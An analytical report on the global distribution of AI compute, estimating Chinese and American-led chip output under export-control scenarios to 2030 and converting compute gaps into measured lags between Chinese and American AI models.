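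| Share of world compute in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and India | Part that Chinese firms use | China's share by use | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 10% | A quarter | 12.5% | 87.5% | 7 to 1 |
| 15% | Two-fifths | 16% | 84% | 5.3 to 1 |

In the last case, China's usable compute is 60% higher than in the first, while everyone else's is 7% lower. Chinese firms would have to use compute in these countries equal to 6% of the world's total, more than the 4.9% they rented worldwide at the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's median estimate. If BIS enforces the November rule, an outcome between the first two cases is more likely.

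## Projecting how fast each bloc's compute grows to 2030

At the end of 2025 China had about 1.86 million of the world's roughly 21 million H100e within its borders. The American-led bloc's compute can grow as fast as TSMC, the memory makers and the power suppliers can expand, while China's growth depends mostly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can make or smuggle.

### The world growth rate

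Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the total compute of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

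The older figure of 3.3-fold growth, which *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, describes the total stock since 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023. Applying it to later years would overstate growth. Three methods give different totals for the end of 2026:

| Method | World stock at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 21 million H100e × 2.6, the growth in capacity over the latest year | 55 million |
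| 21 million + Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million ÷ its share of about 60% | 59 million |
| 21 million × 3.3 | 69 million |

The middle figure is a reasonable starting point, though Liang's estimate of about 44 million in July suggests that it may be low. It implies that chipmakers add 38 million H100e in 2026. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach

38 million × 2.5⁴ ≈ 1.5 billion H100e in 2030 alone

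### Limits on the American-led bloc

Chips are currently the tightest limit on compute growth. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that the shortage is of chips, not power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. The supply of compute can still rise quickly when designers move to faster chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their total compute doubled, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

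HBM is also scarce outside China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia uses about 52% of the world's supply in 2026. Nvidia is considering a version of its next flagship chip, Rubin Ultra, with as little as 192 gigabytes of HBM instead of the terabyte first reported. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories by 2030. Based on memory supply, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's output will rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. That is about 2.1-fold growth a year, already slower than the recent rate for the whole market.

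Power may become the main limit by 2028. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs, according to Epoch AI, or 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100e. Newer chips need less. The plans for Abu Dhabi imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e for the first buildings and 0.45 for later ones with Rubin chips. At those rates the chips of 2026 need about 30 gigawatts. If additions double in each of the next two years, the chips of 2028 will need

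152 million × 0.45 kW ≈ 68 GW

so builders would have to connect more than twice as much power in 2028 as in 2026.

Capital is the hardest limit to escape over several years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that speeding up chip production would take dramatic economic changes. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, additions can grow 2.5-fold only if spending grows 1.8-fold:

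$1 trillion × 1.8⁴ ≈ $10 trillion in 2030

That is almost a tenth of today's gross world product. Individual developers can grow faster for a while. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but this is partly because they are taking a larger share of the world's chips.

On a plausible central path, therefore, additions double in both 2027 and 2028 and then grow by half each year. Spending would reach about $2.3 trillion in 2030. Ignoring chips that owners retire, the world's stock would be 287 million H100e at the end of 2028 and 857 million at the end of 2030. If builders could connect only 30 gigawatts a year, additions would grow only as fast as chips became more efficient. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, the stock would be about 185 million H100e at the end of 2028 and 430 million at the end of 2030.

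### From memory wafers to Chinese compute

Epoch AI projects Huawei's output by following HBM through the supply chain. The baseline leaves out foreign memory, which Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and chips that use slower memory. It therefore estimates what Huawei could keep producing with Chinese HBM alone. The main steps for 2026 can be roughly reconstructed:

1. **Wafers.** CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. The figures for the next two years are 55,000 and 100,000. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.
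2. **Timing.** The 30,000 is a rate for the end of the year, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Allowing for both cuts the year's output fourfold, so CXMT contributes about 30,000 × 12 ÷ 4 = 90,000 wafers.
3. **Huawei's share.** Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which comes to 90,000 × (75% + 10%) ≈ 77,000 wafers.
4. **Usable memory.** Many memory dies fail in production, stacking or packaging. Epoch AI's final result implies about 300 gigabytes of working memory per wafer, or 23 million gigabytes.
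5. **Chips.** The smaller version of the Ascend 950DT has 96 gigabytes, so this is enough for 240,000 chips.
6. **Compute.** At 0.505 H100e per chip, they add about 121,000 H100e.

A forecaster could easily miss the timing step and multiply the year-end monthly rate by twelve, which would wrongly credit Huawei with almost half a million H100e of chips built with Chinese memory.

The same model gives Nvidia's output, so the gap between the companies can be split into the amount of usable HBM each has and the compute each gets from a gigabyte of it:

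| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the product of the two) | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Huawei's actual disadvantage in 2026 is about 25 times, because most of its chips use slower memory or foreign HBM.

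By 2028 China's memory supply improves far more than its chips do. Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte of memory grows because Nvidia moves to Rubin Ultra, while SMIC still makes Huawei's chips on 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes. The estimate of a 9-fold advantage is uncertain because Nvidia has not decided how much memory Rubin Ultra will have.

On this path, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100e, still far less than Nvidia. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

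Epoch AI also makes a rougher, deliberately optimistic calculation for 2030. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei's 2030 chip, the Ascend 980, has 384 gigabytes of memory and that speed continues to double with each generation. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, and Nvidia would have made about seven times as much two years earlier, in 2028.

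### Higher forecasts and Huawei's roadmap

SMIC's capacity supports a much higher forecast. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, not counting the factories Huawei is building for itself. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100e, if it had enough HBM for every logic die that China's leading factories could produce. That is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of actual output, which is limited by memory. A large new source of HBM could therefore greatly increase Huawei's output.

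Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, from the 950 in 2026 to the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies and from more dies in each package. Both changes increase the amount of silicon wasted when there is a defect. The 970 would roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

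Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It will use the technique in phone chips first and in an Ascend only in 2030. Stacking large dies is much harder than stacking small ones. If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the same density of defects leaves

70%^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

of 800-square-millimetre dies working. About half of two-die stacks would be good in a phone chip but only about 1% in a large AI chip, unless the factory tested the dies and discarded the bad ones before bonding.

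A Huawei scientist argues that Nvidia will soon meet the same physical limits as Huawei, according to The Next Web's *Huawei scientist says Nvidia will soon hit the same chip wall*. These limits may eventually slow both companies. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in 2028, on a process already about twice as dense as Huawei's, so the limits are unlikely to help Huawei much before 2030.

The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about China. Its *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will become self-sufficient in AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and in advanced HBM in 2028. It cites Huawei's AI chip revenue, which it puts at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, which puts the company's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion for all of 2025 and an expected $12 billion for 2026. The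 60% growth between those two years fits Epoch AI's estimate of a 55% rise in compute and gives little support to a forecast of rapid acceleration.

### Checking the CFR forecast against the outcome

In December 2025, McGuire forecast Huawei's chip production to 2027 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. In the median case, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. An "aggressive" case doubled each number. Even then, McGuire expected Huawei's compute to fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

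Later estimates allow a check on the first two years. The CFR figures for compute below use the same H100e ratings as Epoch AI:

| | CFR median | CFR aggressive | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | About 800,000 |
| Huawei H100e, 2025 | 316,000 | 632,000 | 570,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei H100e, 2026 | 650,000 | 1.3 million | 880,000 |
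| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | Under 3% | About 4% | 3.8% |

For 2025, the case that McGuire described as very aggressive almost exactly matched the later estimate of the number of chips, and the median case was half that estimate. The 2026 outcome is likely to fall between the two cases. The conclusion about the gap held up much better than the chip count, because Nvidia's output is so large that even doubling Huawei's changes the ratio by only a few percentage points. The forecast that China will remain far behind in total compute therefore deserves more confidence than any forecast of how many chips it will make. The 2026 column is still partly a forecast, and all the later figures are estimates rather than reported sales.

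### Chinese memory, lithography and power in late 2026

Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, by the end of 2026, although only 20% to 30% of its chips met specifications. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. At that yield, CXMT would get almost three times as much usable memory from each wafer, so yields matter about as much as new factories over the next two years. CXMT's product also performed more like the previous generation in tests.

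The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that small-scale production had already begun. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei did not name the source of its HBM. That casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that 240,000 chips would use Chinese HBM in 2026. If none of those chips arrived by the end of the year, Huawei's output for 2026 would be 14% lower.

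China has also begun producing its own immersion lithography machines, which print circuits with deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water. Li describes a move towards limited commercial use (*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026), and Killian sees a possible start of a second supply chain (*China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, 2026). James puts output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130 (*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). The Shanghai company SMEE claims that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography machines are Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). If so, production would be harder for other governments to interrupt, but the figure does not show how well the machines work.

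China is much further from producing extreme-ultraviolet machines. A Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt light source in October, while ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred watts. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the Chinese source is three to five years from mass production, and a complete machine needs far more than a light source. Jo (2026) reaches a similar judgement in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Chinese extreme-ultraviolet lithography is therefore unlikely to add much compute before 2030.

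Electricity is China's clearest advantage. McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation, as in every other part of AI except computing hardware. At the 2.1 kilowatts per H100e of the Horinger data centre, Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need

880,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 1.8 GW

which is a small amount for a country that generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Cheap power lets Chinese companies tolerate inefficient chips, but it cannot replace chips they don't have. It would matter more if a shortage of power slowed American construction while Chinese chip output kept rising.

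Capital is probably not China's main limit either. American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and Goldman Sachs projected that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. But McGuire attributes the low Chinese spending mainly to a lack of chips to buy.

### Whether controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency

Opponents of the controls argue that they create the competitor they are meant to prevent, because Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips become guaranteed customers for Huawei, and their orders pay for research and new factories. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes more generally how a protected home market gives Chinese firms the demand they need to cut costs and fund research. ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that Huawei "has got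 China covered" if the controls continue.

The argument is strongest for software. Nvidia's programming tools improved over many years because leading developers kept finding faults in them. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips now find faults in Huawei's tools, and can tell its engineers what future models will need. Epoch AI thinks this feedback, though still at an early stage, could raise the chips' performance faster than their specifications suggest. The benefits would last even if Washington later lifted the controls.

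American companies also lose revenue that could pay for research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chipmakers $77 billion in sales in the first year. In that model, mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain a combined $62 billion. The estimate covers all semiconductors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips in particular.

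The argument applies much better to controls on chips than to controls on memory and chipmaking machines. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, whereas a ban on selling HBM or lithography machines reduces the number of chips Huawei can supply. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that the machine controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips in volume, and that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips when they can get them.

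Current evidence suggests that supply is a tighter limit than demand. Huawei and three other Chinese makers have raised their prices by 20% to 50%, according to Reuters, and CXMT is starting production at yields normally too low to be worthwhile. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. Companies in this position already have more orders than they can fill, so more demand does little to raise their output in the next year or two.

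Lifting the chip controls might not open China's market to American chips, because Beijing restricted purchases of the H20 and H200 even when American rules allowed them. Beijing was already funding its domestic chip industry before 2022, so some of the industry's progress since then would have happened without the controls.

Machine controls also encourage Chinese substitutes, such as the new immersion machines, but five machines a year replace only a small part of what ASML could sell. Up to 2030, the controls on machines and HBM probably reduce Chinese output by far more than the chip controls increase it. The balance after 2030 is much less certain, because a Chinese industry with its own lithography machines and mature software would no longer depend on foreign permission.

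### Four scenarios for bloc size

The four scenarios below count chips by location, so compute that Chinese firms rent abroad belongs to the American-led bloc, which here includes every country except China. Each scenario starts with about 3.6 million H100e in China at the end of 2026, the middle of the range for lawful and smuggled additions.

In the present-rules scenario, China adds 1.6 million H100e in 2027 and 2.6 million in 2028. The 2028 figure consists of 1 million from Huawei with Chinese HBM, 0.5 million from its competitors using the rest of CXMT's supply, 0.6 million from chips with slower memory, and 0.5 million from smuggling. The scenario assumes that HBM capacity grows tenfold from the end of 2026 to 2030, compared with 18-fold in Epoch AI's optimistic case. This gives 5 million H100e from all sources in 2029 and about 10 million in 2030.

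In the **resumed H200-class sales** scenario, China buys 3 million H200s in 2027 and 4.5 million a year from 2028. These are the volumes McGuire considered for a first and second year of exports. Washington would have to allow sales to China equal to more than half of American purchases, and Beijing would have to admit far more chips than it has so far. Releasing only the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would raise China's compute stock in 2028 by about 8%.

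**Tighter machine controls.** Patel and colleagues found several gaps in the rules in 2025. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American limits six months late or not at all, and neither restricted re-exports from other countries. CXMT could still buy Japanese equipment for the vertical connections in HBM. Closing these gaps would take time to have an effect, because CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. In this scenario, China adds 1.6 million H100e in 2027, 2 million in 2028, 2.5 million in 2029 and 3 million in 2030.

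**Loss of Taiwanese supply.** In this scenario, Taiwan's chip factories stop production in January 2028. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, and its government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible". The American-led bloc therefore gets only a tenth of the compute it planned to add. China loses its smuggled supply and, by assumption, a quarter of its own output.

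| Scenario | End of 2026: China / American-led bloc | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | China's share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 3.6 / 55 million H100e | 8 / 280 million | 23 / 830 million | 2.7% |
| H200-class sales resumed | 3.6 / 55 million | 15 / 270 million | 39 / 820 million | 4.6% |
| Tighter machine controls | 3.6 / 55 million | 7 / 280 million | 13 / 840 million | 1.5% |
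| Loss of Taiwanese supply | 3.6 / 55 million | 7 / 145 million | 17 / 200 million | 8% |

Under present rules, China's compute grows about sixfold in four years, but its share falls from 6% to under 3%, with most of the drop by 2028. After that, rising HBM supply lets China's stock grow about as fast as everyone else's, and the ratio between the blocs settles at around 36 to 1.

China's share depends as much on how fast the world's compute grows as on which rules the United States chooses. If electricity supply limited the world's stock to 430 million H100e in 2030, China's share under present rules would be about 5%, which is higher than its share on the central path with H200 sales.

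The Taiwan scenario is the only one that greatly reduces the American-led bloc's lead. China could suffer more economic damage than the United States but lose a smaller part of its new AI chips, because it makes most of them at home. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, makes a similar case and adds that the United States would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply, but that estimate covers chips of every kind across the whole economy, including those in Chinese factories' exports, and does not measure AI compute.

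The American-led bloc would also keep the chips it had installed before the war. With 130 million H100e in place at the end of 2027, it would still have about 12 times as much compute as China in 2030. That lead would shrink further if the war damaged Samsung's or SK Hynix's factories in South Korea, or if American factories took longer than expected to replace TSMC's advanced packaging.

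## Turning a compute gap into a lag between American and Chinese models

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. A short formula converts the compute ratio into an estimated lag, but the estimate is longer than most lags that testers have measured.

### From a compute ratio to a lag

Let R be the leading bloc's compute divided by the other bloc's, and g the factor by which the leading bloc's compute grows each year. Then

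hardware lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

With shares of 72% and 10%, R is 7.2. At 2.5-fold growth a year this gives

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.97 ÷ 0.92 = 2.15 years, or about 26 months

The same formula works for effective compute. If software efficiency triples every year and both blocs have the same software, American effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year, and the lag shrinks to

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 7.5 = 0.98 years, or about 12 months

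This assumes that new methods reach Chinese developers immediately. If Chinese software were as far behind as Chinese models, the software terms would cancel and the lag would return to 26 months. Shared methods can therefore shorten the lag by up to 14 months.

Epoch AI's data on individual models roughly support the assumption that efficiency triples each year. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher after 2.3 × 10^24 operations, about a ninth as many, which implies a threefold gain each year. Google trained Gemma partly on a larger model's outputs, so the comparison overstates the gain. The lag would be 15 months if efficiency only doubled each year, 9 months if it rose fivefold, and just over 7 if it rose tenfold.

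The lag is how long ago America's stock was the size of China's present stock, so it depends on America's growth rate. A common mistake is to use China's growth rate instead. If China's stock doubles each year, ln 7.2 ÷ ln 2 gives 34 months, which is how long China would need to reach America's present size.

### Measured lags up to the end of 2025

Epoch AI compares the two countries on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. It treats scores within one point as equal.

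Epoch AI used this method and found that the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about 8 months.

These figures are less precise than they look. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under a month of progress. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, is about six points wide, which equals about five months of progress.

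### The measurements of 2026

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found in its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. It performed much like GPT-5, released in August 2025. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

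pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It converts abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task.

The lag was shorter for the next leading Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

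Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar results for cybersecurity alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and just under seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

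In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, although earlier estimates had put China 6 to 12 months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of about 1.5 months on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score.

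Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 attempts, while the best American models achieved it in about 20.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came even closer to the frontier. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

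*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts such scores into a lag in days. It uses a different index from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. When Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

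Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not release the weights, so comparisons of open-weight models exclude it. A developer's own claim is also weak evidence about the lag, as DeepSeek's figures for V4 showed.

### Why the measurements disagree

Testers who examine the same model can reach very different lags. The programmer yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Intelligence Index, and the government institutes used their own tests:

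| Model | Intelligence Index | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | CAISI, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | 6 months |

Much of the difference comes from the use of private tests. A model can score higher on a public test because its developer trained for it or because the answers leaked into the training data. V4 solved 74% of the tasks in a public software benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

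Easy tests also hide differences. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 96%, or within a few points of it, on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, so there is little room to tell them apart. Long tasks tend to show a larger gap, as in the British institute's network attack tests, though the institute treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

Dates matter as much as tests. A lag grows by one day every day until the next Chinese release, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, by Raschka's count, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed about 100 days later. If no better Chinese model appeared in between, the lag rose from 95 to about 195 days and then fell to 64. The average over that period was

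95 + 100 ÷ 2 = 145 days, or nearly five months

although each release seemed to put China only two or three months behind. The choice of release date shifts the result too. K3.1 Pro was on sale 12 days before its weights were public, so its lag was only 52 days by that date.

American companies also use their models before the public can. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Lags measured between public releases don't include this delay between internal use and release, which may be shorter for Chinese developers because they do less safety testing.

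Some published figures give the gap in performance rather than in time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro's score of 337 is 8% below the leader's 368, a larger percentage than China Daily's, but the lag is only three months.

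A gap in points can also mislead when progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months and 8 points on average since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal a lag of almost seven months. The two estimates probably differ because American models improved in large jumps in 2026, so the frontier had only recently moved well beyond the scores open models were reaching.

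That comparison is between open and closed models, but it is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States because most leading Chinese models are open. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report with the same result.

### Why models lag less than hardware

Suppose the true lag is seven months. With effective compute growing 7.5-fold a year, that corresponds to a compute ratio of

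7.5^(7 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.2

but the actual ratio is 7.2. Even if all software were shared, something else would have to make up a factor of about 2.2. At a lag of four months the missing factor is 3.7. Several causes probably contribute, and nobody has measured their separate effects.

#### Published and copied methods

Shared methods are probably the biggest reason the lags that testers measure are shorter than the 26 months that hardware alone implies. A developer that is behind can read published research, study open models and hire people who have worked elsewhere. It also knows which approaches succeeded, so it can skip experiments that failed.

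DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest example. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024 but did not publish its full method. R1 matched them 130 days later by Raschka's measure. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, attributes this to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did.

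But if software efficiency only triples each year, sharing cannot explain a lag below 12 months, because the 12-month figure already assumes that both blocs have the same software.

#### Training on American models' outputs

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can save the weaker developer much of the compute needed to discover good answers by trial and error, so it could shorten the lag to less than 12 months.

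The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms help supply training data to Chinese developers. Anthropic has also traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies several times. This is good evidence that distillation happens, but it does not establish how many months it saves Chinese developers.

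The commentator scaling01 tried to date its effect by comparing rates of progress on the Intelligence Index. Chinese scores have risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, but scaling01 does not consider this a good estimate. Catching up may be easier than leading, and Chinese developers may have concentrated on the skills that the index tests.

K3 is much weaker at hacking than at general tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their models' outputs learns less about hacking. But K3 could show the same weakness if Moonshot had trained it mainly for popular public tests. Distillation also does not easily explain why K3 beat every American model at building web pages, since a model trained on another's outputs does not usually surpass it without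 further training.

#### Efficient design under scarcity

Chinese developers say that a lack of chips limits them. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. A company short of chips has a strong reason to get more from each one.

By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, with about 1% of the training compute. DeepSeek's models are also cheap to use. In the British tests, a long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4 and $85 with an older Anthropic model of at least equal ability. Prices include profit margins, however, so they don't measure compute directly.

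American companies have also trained efficient models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached R1's score in August 2025 with only slightly more training compute. Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of training compute for its ability, so comparing it with R1 exaggerates the Chinese advantage. Moonshot's recent progress also came partly from building a larger model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4, and scaling01 finds that it reasons less efficiently than American models. Better design probably explains less of the short lag than the most famous examples suggest.

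#### Rented chips

Counting compute by use raises China's share from about 10% to about 14%. The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 7.2 to about 5.1, and the calculated lag falls from 12 months to 10.

The effect on the best models may be larger, because Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest ones on rented chips. Smuggled chips also help, but the 10% share already includes at least some of them.

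#### American compute that serves customers

American companies use much of their compute for purposes other than building better models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a third of American-owned compute and only about 1.6 times what all Chinese firms used, including rented compute. Even those three developers use part of their compute to answer customers' requests.

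The comparison makes China's position look better than it is, because China's total also covers many companies and uses. The share of compute that goes to research would have to be less than half as large in the United States as in China to explain the whole missing factor of 2.2. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, suggested the opposite at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said that OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to meet customer demand.

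Serving customers is therefore probably a modest cause of the short lag. It may lengthen the lag later, because the revenue pays for more chips. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

### What a short lag implies about the controls

Critics take the short lag as evidence that export controls have failed. They argue that three months is too little time for the United States to gain much from its lead, and Interconnects points out that Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI using far fewer resources.

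The argument that a short lag shows export controls have failed combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that compute matters little, so even perfect controls would not hold China back. The other is that the controls leak, and Chinese developers have trained good models on chips they bought before the rules tightened, rented abroad or smuggled in. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to rely on Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, which supports the second claim much better than the first. A short lag also does not show that the controls had no effect, because Chinese models might have matched or surpassed American ones without them.

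Supporters of the controls answer that compute first affects how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve, and only later affects the lag between models. A company can concentrate its chips on one good model and still have too few to offer it widely or to test many ideas for the next one. A compute gap would matter more as AI systems do more of the research, since extra chips could then run more automated researchers.

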